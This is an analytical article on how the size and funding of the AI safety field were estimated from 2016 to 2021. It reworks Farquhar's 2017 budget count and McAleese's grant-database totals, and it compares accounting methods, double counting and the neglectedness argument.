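# Estimates of the size and funding of the AI safety field, 2016 to 2021

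## What was counted, and why

The people who tried to measure AI safety used the term to mean work intended to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The first organisations devoted to it appeared in the 2000s. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject a wider audience in 2014, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought it a far larger one after its release in November 2022. From 2016 to 2021, a handful of people tried to estimate how many researchers the field had and how much money it spent, working mostly from staff pages, grant announcements and conversations with people in the field. Their published figures differ several-fold, partly because they chose to count different things.

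### The boundary of the field

Most counts of the AI safety field left out problems such as self-driving cars hitting pedestrians or hiring software that discriminates. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar on the website of AI Impacts, a small research group, counted only organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) from machine superintelligence. It excluded near-term AI policy. It also excluded mainstream computer science on topics such as verification (proving that a program meets its specification), because Farquhar found the relevance and budgets of that work too hard to assess.

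This test depends partly on motive. Two researchers could write nearly the same paper on checking a neural network's behaviour, and the count would include only the one who saw it as a contribution to AI safety. For organisations that focused only partly on AI safety, Farquhar used their mix of projects to estimate the proportion to count. That is sensible, but someone else could set the boundary differently and get quite a different estimate of the field's size.

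Within AI safety, most sources separate technical research from governance research. Technical research is machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual work on making advanced systems safe, such as training a system to pursue the goal its designers intended even in situations they never tested. Governance research deals with policy, strategy and institutions, such as how governments should regulate advanced AI or how rival developers might avoid a race. An early report by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, made the same distinction, with robustness and "goal-alignment" on one side and law, ethics, economics and policy on the other. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017) similarly divides the risks into misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which concern how influential actors will respond to the technology.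 Some writers use "AI strategy" or "non-technical work" instead of "governance".

A few funders and research groups recur in almost every estimate. The dates here come from Rice and Naik's *Timeline of AI safety*.

- Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and increased its giving considerably from then on.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, does outreach and gave an early round of research grants.
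- The Long-Term Future Fund, part of a set of donor funds called Effective Altruism Funds, began in 2017 and gradually turned towards grants to individuals.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund took over in 2019 the job of giving away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 under another name, does technical research and in these years put little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI.
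- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded at Oxford in 2005 with Bostrom as director, worked mainly on strategy and other large questions about the future.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a technical research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, which opened in 2016.

### Counting people

A headcount is the number of people who work on AI safety, however much time they spend on it. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work of one full-time person, so two people working half time make one FTE.

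In a hypothetical university lab, a professor gives a fifth of her time to AI safety, an engineer gives half, and two doctoral students work on nothing else. The headcount is four, and the full-time-equivalent (FTE) total is 0.2 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.7. Counting only people who work on AI safety full time gives two.

All of these answers are right, but comparing one writer's headcount with another writer's FTE figure for a later year makes the difference in method look like growth or decline. The comparison is even more misleading if one count includes managers and fundraisers and the other includes only researchers.

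### Counting money

Funding estimates, unlike headcounts, depend on whether money is counted when it is awarded or when it is spent. Suppose a foundation awards a research centre $5 million in 2019 for five years of work, and the centre spends it evenly. Award-year accounting counts all $5 million in 2019, while spending-year accounting counts $1 million in each of the five years of work.

| Year | Award-year accounting | Spending-year accounting |
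|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2020 | 0 | $1 million |
| 2021 | 0 | $1 million |
| 2022 | 0 | $1 million |
| 2023 | 0 | $1 million |

When grants are counted by award year, funding appears to rise sharply in 2019 and fall sharply in 2020, even though the same people were working in both years. The accounting method also changes the total for 2016 to 2021. Counting by award year includes the full $5 million, while counting by spending year includes only $3 million, because the last two years of work fall after 2021.

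Some grants have been large enough that the way they are dated greatly changes the annual totals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy over five years. Award-year accounting assigns the full amount to 2019, while spreading it evenly gives $11 million a year. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Benjamin Hilton's 2022 profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the entire field spent around $50 million in 2020, which is less than the full CSET grant.

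Counting grants in the year they are awarded avoids guesswork, because funders usually announce the sum and the date. Counting them in the year they are spent better reflects the amount of work done, but requires assuming a spending schedule. AI Impacts dated money by when the work was done where possible, and noted that grants often take several months to get through university bureaucracies.

Regranting, in which one fund gives money to another that then makes its own grants, can also cause double counting. If Fund A gives $2 million to Fund B, and Fund B passes all of it on to research groups, the two funds' grants add up to $4 million, but the researchers have received only $2 million. Counting only the final grants avoids this, but the counter must know where Fund B's money came from, and a list of grants may not show that.

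An early case of possible double-counting involved the $10 million that Elon Musk gave FLI to regrant to researchers. Some of FLI's money, from Musk and from Open Philanthropy, went to a strategy centre at FHI, so the same dollars could be counted under the donors, FLI and FHI. AI Impacts listed the centre only under FHI, but Farquhar still warned that some double-counting might remain.

### The argument from neglectedness

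Most of the people who made these estimates belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide where their money or careers would do the most good. They were used to measuring things. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* traces the founding of 80,000 Hours to a chart that ranked health treatments by how much illness each dollar prevents. When Open Philanthropy took up AI risk in 2016, Karnofsky justified the choice in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by the funder's standard criteria for a cause: importance, tractability (roughly, whether effort is likely to help) and neglectedness.

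People estimated the field's size and funding to judge how neglected it was. The first few people to work on a problem can take the most promising projects, leaving the rest to later arrivals, so an extra person or dollar should do more where few are already at work. For someone choosing a career, the value of one more worker matters more than the average value per worker, and it can be much lower. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives an example in which work in an area averages close to 10 units of value per person, but the next person adds only 5.

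An error in the funding count directly affects estimates of what a donor can accomplish. In an article for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin put annual funding for AI safety at $10 million, scored the problem 8 out of 12 for neglectedness on that basis, and guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1 per cent. On those numbers, the reduction would cost another $10 million a year. If the true total had been $30 million, doubling it would have cost another $30 million a year, and if that still reduced the risk by 1 per cent, each extra dollar would have achieved a third as much.

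The argument has weak points even when the count is right. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, the rule may fail for a cause that almost nobody works on, because the first people to take it up have to do the setup work. A new researcher with no supervisor or colleagues may well get less done than the twentieth one. Oesterheld (2020) points out in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that the word has several definitions. A cause may count as neglected if more resources would let more promising work go ahead, if you care about it much more than the rest of society does, or if few people or dollars are already devoted to it. A census measures neglectedness only in the last sense, but readers can easily take it as a measure of the others.

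80,000 Hours had contrasted about $9 million for the cause with more than 100 times as much for developing AI. Sadoff objected more bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* that this did not make $9 million insufficient. The logic seems right to me as far as budget size alone is concerned, because how much money a problem needs depends on what the work costs.

The same organisations used the low figures to recruit. Hilton's profile, which advises readers on their careers, lists its $50 million figure and a count of around 300 people under "Neglectedness". 80,000 Hours (2020) acknowledged in a podcast introduction that arguments for working on AI had already moved millions of dollars and prompted many career changes. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that effective altruism and the overlapping rationality community shape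 the whole discussion of AI risk, and that journalists rarely mention this influence.

None of this shows that anyone deliberately lowered an estimate. Farquhar lists the post's weaknesses at length, and an outsider would have struggled to get some of the data, which came from asking researchers how they spent their time. But a small field was a convenient finding for recruiters, which is reason enough to redo the calculations.

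### Was public attention really low?

Making Science Public's *AI safety* (2024) shows that mentions of "AI safety" in English-language news rose sharply shortly after the release of ChatGPT. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Stewart (2023) used Google search data and found that OpenAI, founded in December 2015, had for most of its existence drawn fewer American searches than Blockbuster Video, which had gone out of business the year before OpenAI was founded. After ChatGPT, searches for OpenAI rose about fifteenfold. Searches for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, rose over the whole decade and roughly quadrupled in the last two years of the data, but were still only about as common as searches for colonising the moon. Stewart could not tell by eye whether ChatGPT had affected them.

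It is much more doubtful that attention had also dropped since 2014 and 2015. The best evidence for a drop comes from *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), which searched American news articles from 2012 to 2020 and sorted those about AI by theme. The share of AI articles in its "Killer Robots" theme, whose search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", peaked in 2015 and was 0.2 per cent in 2020. But the theme mainly concerns autonomous weapons, and the 2015 peak coincided with a burst of activity by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

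The theme's share of AI news fell while the total volume of AI news rose. Imbrie and colleagues recorded 480 uses of the theme in nine years, an average of 53 a year, and 96 of those came in 2020 alone. The set of sources also changed over time, and it did not include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*.

A search closer to the subject gives the opposite result. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched English-language news for "existential risk" together with AI and found over 2,000 articles since 2005, with interest picking up from around 2017. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* reports on articles in three American newspapers that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". AI was practically absent from them through 2015, so on this measure there was no earlier peak.

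Rice and Naik call the period from 2013 to 2022 the "mainstreaming" of AI safety. In their table, Google Scholar results for "artificial intelligence safety" rise from 34,600 in 2016 to 52,700 in 2019, then fall to 43,700 in 2020. These counts deserve little weight. The same search returns 683 results for 1980, two decades before MIRI existed, so it must include a great deal of work unrelated to the field.

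## Farquhar's count of budgets, 2014 to 2017

In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) gave only an upper bound on funding for research on the risks from superintelligent machines, which it put at "well under $10 million a year". Sebastian Farquhar, then at a small policy group called the Global Priorities Project, later gave a figure for each year. His post, dated 1 February 2017, first appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, and AI Impacts reposted it later that month. FLI had funded the research project behind it.

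Farquhar put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. By his figures, spending grew 87 per cent in 2015 and 100 per cent in 2016, and was expected to grow another 60 per cent in 2017. MIRI and FHI did almost all of the work in 2014. The table gives his breakdown in millions of dollars. Its total for 2017 is $9.09 million, compared with $10.5 million on his chart, and later writers have mostly quoted the lower number.

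| Field of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | left open |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

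Farquhar's published table swaps the ethics and outreach figures, so it shows $1.10 million going to outreach in 2017. His spreadsheet lists that money under ethics, and the table here follows the spreadsheet. The error doesn't affect the totals, but it makes it look as if outreach was about to grow more than sixfold, although Farquhar wrote in the same post that there was little focused outreach.

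### From projects to dollars

A project qualified if the people running it called it AI safety work, or if people in the field pointed Farquhar to it as such. In practice, a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have been enough. Of the 45 rows in the spreadsheet, 31 cite FLI's list of 2015 grant recipients, including work on verifying cyber-physical systems and on AI threats to the financial system. Farquhar left out mainstream research on verification but included work on the same topic when FLI funded it. FLI funded a wide range of projects, and its *2015 grant program* includes a proposal for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work.

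The post also claims that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, but the spreadsheet doesn't support this. Several of its 45 rows belong to the same institution, and it lists closer to 30 distinct organisations.

Farquhar counted only a share of the budget of organisations that worked partly on AI safety. For FLI itself, he included only $30,000 for media outreach and $50,000 for a conference in 2016. But he seems to have counted nearly all of FHI's budget, although AI was not its only subject. His two FHI rows, one for its general strategy work and one for the strategy centre that FLI helped to fund, total $1.2 million for 2016. Open Philanthropy's write-up of a grant to FHI puts the institute's revenue and expenses at around £1 million a year each, or about $1.25 million at early-2017 exchange rates.

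In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced about $7 million in grants for 37 research teams (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). Farquhar assumed that the teams spent none of it that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the remaining 32 per cent later. On the full $7 million, that is $2.59 million in 2016, $2.17 million in 2017 and $2.24 million afterwards. He took the percentages from aggregate data and warned in his AI Impacts post that they would be wrong for individual grants.

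Companies did not publish safety budgets, so Farquhar estimated them from staff time. He asked some of the companies' researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time each researcher spent on AI safety. He then multiplied that time by a guessed cost of $300,000 per full-time researcher, including overheads and computing.

Two rows from the spreadsheet show the methods at work, again in millions of dollars.

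| Row | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, technical safety team | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Rough staff count from a conversation |
| University of California, Berkeley, "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning" | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.11 | FLI grant |

If the $0.13 million in the Berkeley row is 37 per cent of the grant, the whole grant was about $0.35 million. The $0.11 million for 2017 is 31 per cent of that total, and about the same amount is left for later years.

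The DeepMind figure for 2016, $1.00 million, is less reliable. At $300,000 each, it would pay for 3.3 researchers for a full year, which fits the size of the team at the end of 2016. But Farquhar says in a footnote that most of the new hires arrived at the end of the year, so he appears to have counted a full year's cost for people who worked for a few weeks. If DeepMind instead spent about what it did in 2015, the 2016 total would drop to $5.96 million, and the field would have grown by 82 per cent that year instead of doubling.

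The figure for OpenAI has a smaller problem of the same kind. Its row lists $0.15 million for 2015, or half a researcher's time for a year, but OpenAI did not open until that December.

### What produced the doubling in 2016

Spending rose by $3.28 million between 2015 and 2016. Projects with FLI money, including the strategy centre at FHI, account for about $2.1 million of the rise, and companies account for another $0.9 million. Other budgets changed very little. MIRI's main budget rose by $100,000, and FHI's general strategy budget fell by the same amount.

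The doubling depends almost entirely on the FLI spending schedule and the guess about company researchers. Neither is unreasonable, but dating the grants differently would reverse the trend. If Farquhar had counted all $7 million in 2015, when FLI made the awards, the total would have fallen from about $10 million in 2015 to about $4 million in 2016.

Farquhar's choice was the better one for measuring work. The 2016 jump seems to reflect new people taking up the subject. But most of it came from one round of grants that were due to run out, so it is not evidence of a new, continuing source of income. Farquhar raised the possibility of a funding cliff in 2018.

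The increase in 2015 had a different breakdown. MIRI's budget grew by $0.70 million, companies' budgets rose from zero to $0.70 million, and the new strategy centre added $0.13 million.

### Researchers at the end of 2016

Farquhar also gave staff numbers for the largest technical groups. MIRI was the largest, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came second, with 3 to 4 FTE, which he based on hearsay about hiring that the company had not confirmed. The AI Impacts post also gives an ambiguous estimate for OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group at the time, which "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs".

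The range of 0.5 to 1.5 FTE applies to Google Brain and OpenAI separately, not to the two combined. In his spreadsheet, Farquhar entered $0.45 million for OpenAI in 2016, which is 1.5 researchers at $300,000 each, and his note suggests one person working full time and another half time. He entered $0.15 million for Google Brain, or half a researcher. Together, the two organisations had about 2 FTE.

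Adding the four groups gives 12 to 13 technical researchers. The sum combines a headcount for MIRI with FTEs for the other groups, and it leaves out everyone at universities, where FLI grants were supporting a couple of dozen small projects. Still, the estimates cover so few people that one hire would have tripled Google Brain's safety staff.

### The salary effect

Several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI during these years. Farquhar warned that such moves inflate his totals, because a lightly funded non-profit researcher who takes a job at OpenAI then costs roughly ten times as much in his model.

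A hypothetical researcher does AI safety work full time on a $30,000 grant, then joins a company and continues the same work. Farquhar's count includes $30,000 for this person before the move and $300,000 after it. Measured spending rises by $270,000, but the number of people in the field does not change. If ten people did this in one year, measured spending would rise by $2.7 million, which is most of the growth that Farquhar found in 2016.

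The tenfold figure applies only to people who previously cost very little. MIRI spent $1.75 million in 2016 and had seven research fellows, or $250,000 per fellow including other staff and the office. On that basis, a move from MIRI to DeepMind would raise the cost per researcher by a fifth.

Leaving companies out of the totals gives an upper limit on how much the salary effect distorted them. Without companies, spending rose 47 per cent, from $1.75 million in 2014 to $2.58 million in 2015, and then 92 per cent, to $4.96 million in 2016. The arrival of company researchers accounts for nearly half of the 2015 increase when companies are included, so moves between employers could have had a large effect on that year's growth. The salary effect can't explain much of the growth in 2016, because spending nearly doubled even without companies.

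Farquhar's guess of $300,000 may have been too low or too high. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) later estimated the full cost of an employee at four AI companies, using the rule of thumb that an employee costs about twice their gross salary. The estimates were $300,000 at Conjecture, a London start-up, $400,000 at DeepMind, and $600,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pay had probably risen a lot in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't show that Farquhar was wrong. Doubling his guess would raise the 2016 total from $6.56 million to $8.16 million, and growth that year would barely change, at 105 per cent.

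It is unclear whether higher spending of this kind is only an artefact. Farquhar noted in a footnote that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere, in which case the extra money would be paying for more valuable work. He had no evidence either way, and a budget count can't provide any.

### Nine million or ten and a half?

The charts in the post show $10.5 million for 2017, while the table shows $9.09 million. Wiblin wrote that global spending "will come to only $9 million in 2017", although his summary box rounds this up to $10 million. McAleese's overview also has about $9 million, but presents the forecast as an estimate of what the field spent.

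Most of the gap comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that trains people in reasoning and had links to the AI safety community. Farquhar did not have its 2017 budget, so he marked the entry in his table as still to come and assumed $1 million for the charts only. Adding that to $9.09 million gives $10.09 million, which leaves about $0.4 million unexplained. The spreadsheet's rows for 2017, which include CFAR at $1 million, add up to $10.06 million, so they do not explain the difference either. Farquhar revised the post on 7 February after comments, so the chart and the table may come from different drafts, but this is a guess.

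The lower figure is the better one to compare with 2016. CFAR spent $920,000 in 2015, but Farquhar's count includes nothing for it that year and only $40,000 in 2016. His $1 million for 2017 therefore appears as $960,000 of new spending, although CFAR was about the same size as before. Without CFAR, the forecast growth for 2017 is about 39 per cent, a clear slowdown after the doubling in 2016. The chart's 60 per cent makes the slowdown look much milder.

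Andrew Critch, whom Farquhar thanks for help with the post, did his own tally from the same database. His *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI* gives a total of $9 million a year, of which $5 million went to 24 technical projects and $4 million to 20 related efforts such as recruitment. The median technical project had $100,000 a year. The median for 2017 in the current spreadsheet is about $60,000, so he probably used a different version.

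Critch also called Farquhar's definition of the field "much more liberal" than his own. Critch, who was close to the data, thought the count included too much, whereas most complaints about such counts are that they miss relevant work. When the MIT Media Lab and a Harvard centre announced a large initiative on the social challenges of AI, he welcomed it but refused to call it alignment research. Farquhar noted $27 million for a centre at the Media Lab but left it out of his forecast because the centre's plans were unspecified. Even half of that sum, counted in one year, would have exceeded the rest of the field's budget.

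### What the field spent in 2017

Farquhar called his 2017 numbers "a very loose guess". He had not asked the new centres how fast they could hire, and he left out Yoshua Bengio's forthcoming centre and any second round of FLI grants. No second edition of the count seems to have followed. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI quarterly update July 2017* (2017) announced that he was leaving to do a doctorate at Oxford, which may be the reason.

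MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million in 2017, compared with the $2.08 million Farquhar had forecast for its technical work. He was right to leave out the second round of FLI grants. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), the competition opened only in December, too late to pay for any research that year.

Other entries look too low. The spreadsheet has no row for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had a budget of around $750,000 and probably spent a bit less than half of it on AI. There is a larger discrepancy for CHAI, which Farquhar put at $0.50 million but Wiblin described as having a budget of several million dollars a year. Both could be right, because a new centre can have money for staff it has not yet hired, and Farquhar had warned that slow hiring would hold spending down.

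If CHAI did spend $2 million, the table's total rises from $9.09 million to about $10.8 million, using about $350,000 for the Cambridge centre and the lower figure for MIRI, but still leaving out CFAR. Some of the forecast spending may never have led to any work, though. The forecast includes $0.50 million for an ethics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, about which Farquhar had few details, and another $0.50 million for a new centre at Cambridge that had spent a tenth of that the year before. A total of around $10 million is plausible for 2017, but nobody has confirmed it.

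Counting grants awarded in 2017 gives a much higher total than Farquhar's count of budgets. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists Open Philanthropy grants that year of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. Together, these are more than three times Farquhar's highest forecast for the whole field. His entry for OpenAI that year was $0.45 million, because he was counting the time of one and a half researchers.

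## Yearly totals from grant databases, 2017 to 2021

For *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, posted in 2023 and updated in January 2025, Stephen McAleese picked out the AI safety grants in the records that the main funds publish and added them up by year. Farquhar had instead built his totals from the budgets of the organisations doing the work. McAleese wanted to count only work on the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, so he left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs.

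The relevant funds for 2017 to 2021 are Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. McAleese also included the FTX Future Fund, but it didn't open until February 2022. The "Other" category consists mostly of large cryptocurrency gifts.

McAleese's chart leaves out smaller funds, university research grants, most individual donations and companies' spending on their own safety teams, so he thought his totals were probably too low. The individual donations look minor. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, gave $22.7 million in 2021. McAleese estimated that about $2.27 million of this went to charities concerned with the long-term future, and that AI safety got about $1 million. Some of that money went through the Long-Term Future Fund, so adding it all to the chart would count some donations twice.

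The start dates of the databases can also distort the yearly totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records begin in 2019, but Jaan Tallinn was already giving money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports research groups. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, he funded the initiative's grants programme from 2017, and it made more grants in 2018. A chart built from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's records will show his giving starting in 2019, which makes the field's funding appear to grow faster than it did.

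### Removing the double count

About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese subtracted those transfers from Open Philanthropy's total and counted the fund's own grants in full.

Suppose Open Philanthropy gives the Long-Term Future Fund $3 million in December 2020. The next year, the fund grants $2 million of it to AI safety researchers and $1 million to pandemic work. McAleese's method counts $2 million in 2021, which correctly excludes the pandemic money and places the rest in the year researchers received it. But the method credits the $2 million to the fund, so Open Philanthropy's share of the field's funding looks smaller than it was.

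Some money may still be counted twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also given the Long-Term Future Fund significant sums, and McAleese mentions removing only Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund. The error can't be large, because he estimated the Long-Term Future Fund's AI safety grants at only about $10 million in total.

A repeat of this exercise would need to check for other overlaps. Grants that Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, makes on Open Philanthropy's recommendation appear in both organizations' databases. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for 2026 lists Tallinn and Moskovitz as joint donors, so the funders are no longer as separate as they were from 2017 to 2021.

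Jacco (2025) had the same difficulty when totalling effective altruist funding for all causes in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*. An earlier compiler had handled the overlap between Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, by deleting every GiveWell grant that had Open Philanthropy among its donors. This removed too much, because if Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 of a $1 million grant, deleting the grant also removes $600,000 from other donors. Jacco instead subtracted the overlap from Open Philanthropy's figures, as McAleese did.

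### What each fund gave

In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, McAleese shows the totals for 2017 to 2021 in a bar chart. The text gives a multi-year total for each fund and a separate figure for 2023. Subtracting the 2023 figure from the multi-year total sets a rough upper limit on what each fund gave from 2017 to 2021, because the remainder still includes 2022.

| Fund | AI safety grants to the end of 2023 | 2023 alone | Remainder |
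|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $336 million | $46 million | $290 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $53 million | $30 million | $23 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $10 million | $4.3 million | $5.7 million |

The subtraction is valid only if the multi-year totals stop at the end of 2023, as the post's charts for the individual funds do. If so, the three funds had given about $319 million by the end of 2022, about 90% of it from Open Philanthropy.

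The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $23 million was probably not spread evenly over the four years it covers. The *Timeline of AI safety* puts Tallinn's grantmaking in 2021 at $15 million to $20 million, mostly through this fund and much of it for AI safety. It attributes the increase mainly to a pledge he had made in 2020 and a steep rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. If most of that money went to AI safety, 2021 accounts for roughly half of the fund's four-year total.

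McAleese also wrote that funding rose by about $13 million a year on average. This is little help in estimating funding before 2022, because an average of yearly changes depends only on the totals for the first and last years. The figure also looks too high. In a comment under the post, McAleese put the total for 2024 at $111.2 million. Even if funding had started from zero in 2014, when the chart begins, the average rise would be $11.1 million a year. He may have fitted a trend line, or the $13 million may come from an earlier version of the chart.

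### Why the totals jump

Grant databases count the full amount of a grant in the year it was awarded. McAleese wrote that Open Philanthropy's giving varies so much from year to year because it makes large multi-year grants, such as a five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2021.

Open Philanthropy had made two much larger awards before that. The table lists them with some of its other grants from the period.

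| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 |
| 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $3,750,000 |
| 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55,000,000 |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 |
| 2019 | AI Fellowship, for doctoral students | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | AI Fellowship | $2,300,000 |
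| 2021 | CHAI | about $11,000,000 |
| 2021 | AI Fellowship | $1,000,000 |

The amount for the Future of Humanity Institute comes from Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), and the fellowship amounts come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, which lists them by class.

McAleese may have left the OpenAI and CSET grants out of his chart, since he chose the CHAI grant as an example and they were about three and five times as large, but it is unclear from the text of his post. Together they come to $85 million, a quarter of the $336 million he gives for Open Philanthropy. His average of $1.67 million per grant implies about 200 grants. If these two are included, removing them would lower the average to about $1.26 million.

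How a funder files its grants also affects the total. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists four grants to that institute from 2017 to 2020, worth $626,000 altogether, under "Global Catastrophic Risks". A total that counts only grants filed under AI risk will omit them. At least one clearly belongs in an AI safety total, because the $100,000 awarded in May 2017 was mainly for running a call for technical research proposals on risks from advanced AI, according to a copy of the grant record on Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site.

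Some grants reach the public database late or never. For 2024 and 2025, Jacco adjusted Open Philanthropy's figures to allow for grants it had not yet published or did not intend to publish, and warned that the adjusted figures could not be compared with those for earlier years. Late entries should matter little for 2017 to 2021 by now, but grants that Open Philanthropy chose not to publish would still be missing, and there is no obvious way to estimate them.

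### The same grants by spending year

The lengths of five of the grants above are known. OpenAI's grant ran for three years at $10 million a year. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists MIRI's 2017 grant as lasting three years, and Open Philanthropy lists the 2019 grant as lasting two. The CSET and CHAI grants were for five years each. The five grants total $102.4 million, equal to more than a third of the $290 million left for Open Philanthropy's giving before 2023.

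The next table counts these five grants both ways, in millions of dollars. The spending-year rows divide each grant evenly over calendar years, starting with the year of the award. Open Philanthropy also made other grants, so a zero for 2018 or 2020 doesn't mean it gave nothing that year.

| Grants included | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | After 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five, by award year | 33.75 | 0 | 57.65 | 0 | 11.00 | 0 |
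| All five, by spending year | 11.25 | 11.25 | 23.58 | 12.33 | 13.20 | 30.80 |
| Without OpenAI, by award year | 3.75 | 0 | 57.65 | 0 | 11.00 | 0 |
| Without OpenAI, by spending year | 1.25 | 1.25 | 13.58 | 12.33 | 13.20 | 30.80 |
| Without OpenAI or CSET, by award year | 3.75 | 0 | 2.65 | 0 | 11.00 | 0 |
| Without OpenAI or CSET, by spending year | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.58 | 1.33 | 2.20 | 8.80 |

The total for the five grants falls by four-fifths between 2019 and 2021 when counted by award year, but by less than half when counted by spending year. The fall in spending has a different cause, the overlap in 2019 between the last $10 million for OpenAI and the first $11 million for CSET. Without OpenAI, the 2019 peak almost disappears and the total stays close to $13 million for three years.

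Splitting a grant evenly across its years is still a guess. CSET opened in 2019 and had to hire its staff, so it probably spent less than $11 million that year and more later. Once the two big grants are excluded, small choices about timing also affect the totals. MIRI received its 2017 grant in October, so spreading it by month assigns only $0.31 million to 2017 and leaves $0.94 million for 2020. The last row of the table would then begin 0.31, 1.25, 2.58, 2.26, and the drop in 2020 would be much smaller.

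McAleese tried a different remedy, which was to smooth the totals with an exponential moving average. Each year's smoothed figure is a weighted average of that year's raw total and the previous year's smoothed figure:

smoothed total = *a* × this year's total + (1 − *a*) × last year's smoothed total

He first set *a* at 0.33. After a reader questioned the formula, he raised it to 0.4, which by a common rule of thumb corresponds to averaging over about four years. With that weight, CSET's $55 million grant adds $22 million in 2019, $13.2 million in 2020 and $7.9 million in 2021. Splitting the grant evenly would add $11 million a year.

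Smoothing makes the chart easier to read and doesn't require knowing how long each grant lasts. But it spreads every grant over the same long period, whether it is CSET's or a student's six-month grant, so the chart shows money in years when nobody was spending it. If the funder has published a grant's length, it is better to use that.

### Do OpenAI and CSET belong in the total?

Open Philanthropy made the $30 million OpenAI grant as part of its work on AI risk, but there are good reasons not to count the full amount as safety funding. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. OpenAI could use the grant for that work because it was for general support.

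Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence at OpenAI. Under the agreement, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member oversaw the organization's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader partnership in response.

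Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. It justified the grant partly by arguing that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This is an argument for paying to have a say in OpenAI's decisions, and it could be right even if the grant funded no safety research.

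The whole grant belongs in a total of what donors spent to reduce AI risk, but most of it doesn't belong in a total of what the field spent on research. Farquhar forecast that OpenAI's safety researchers would cost $0.45 million in 2017, when the grant's instalment was $10 million. His forecast was rough, but the actual figure would have to be more than 20 times higher for the whole instalment to count as safety work.

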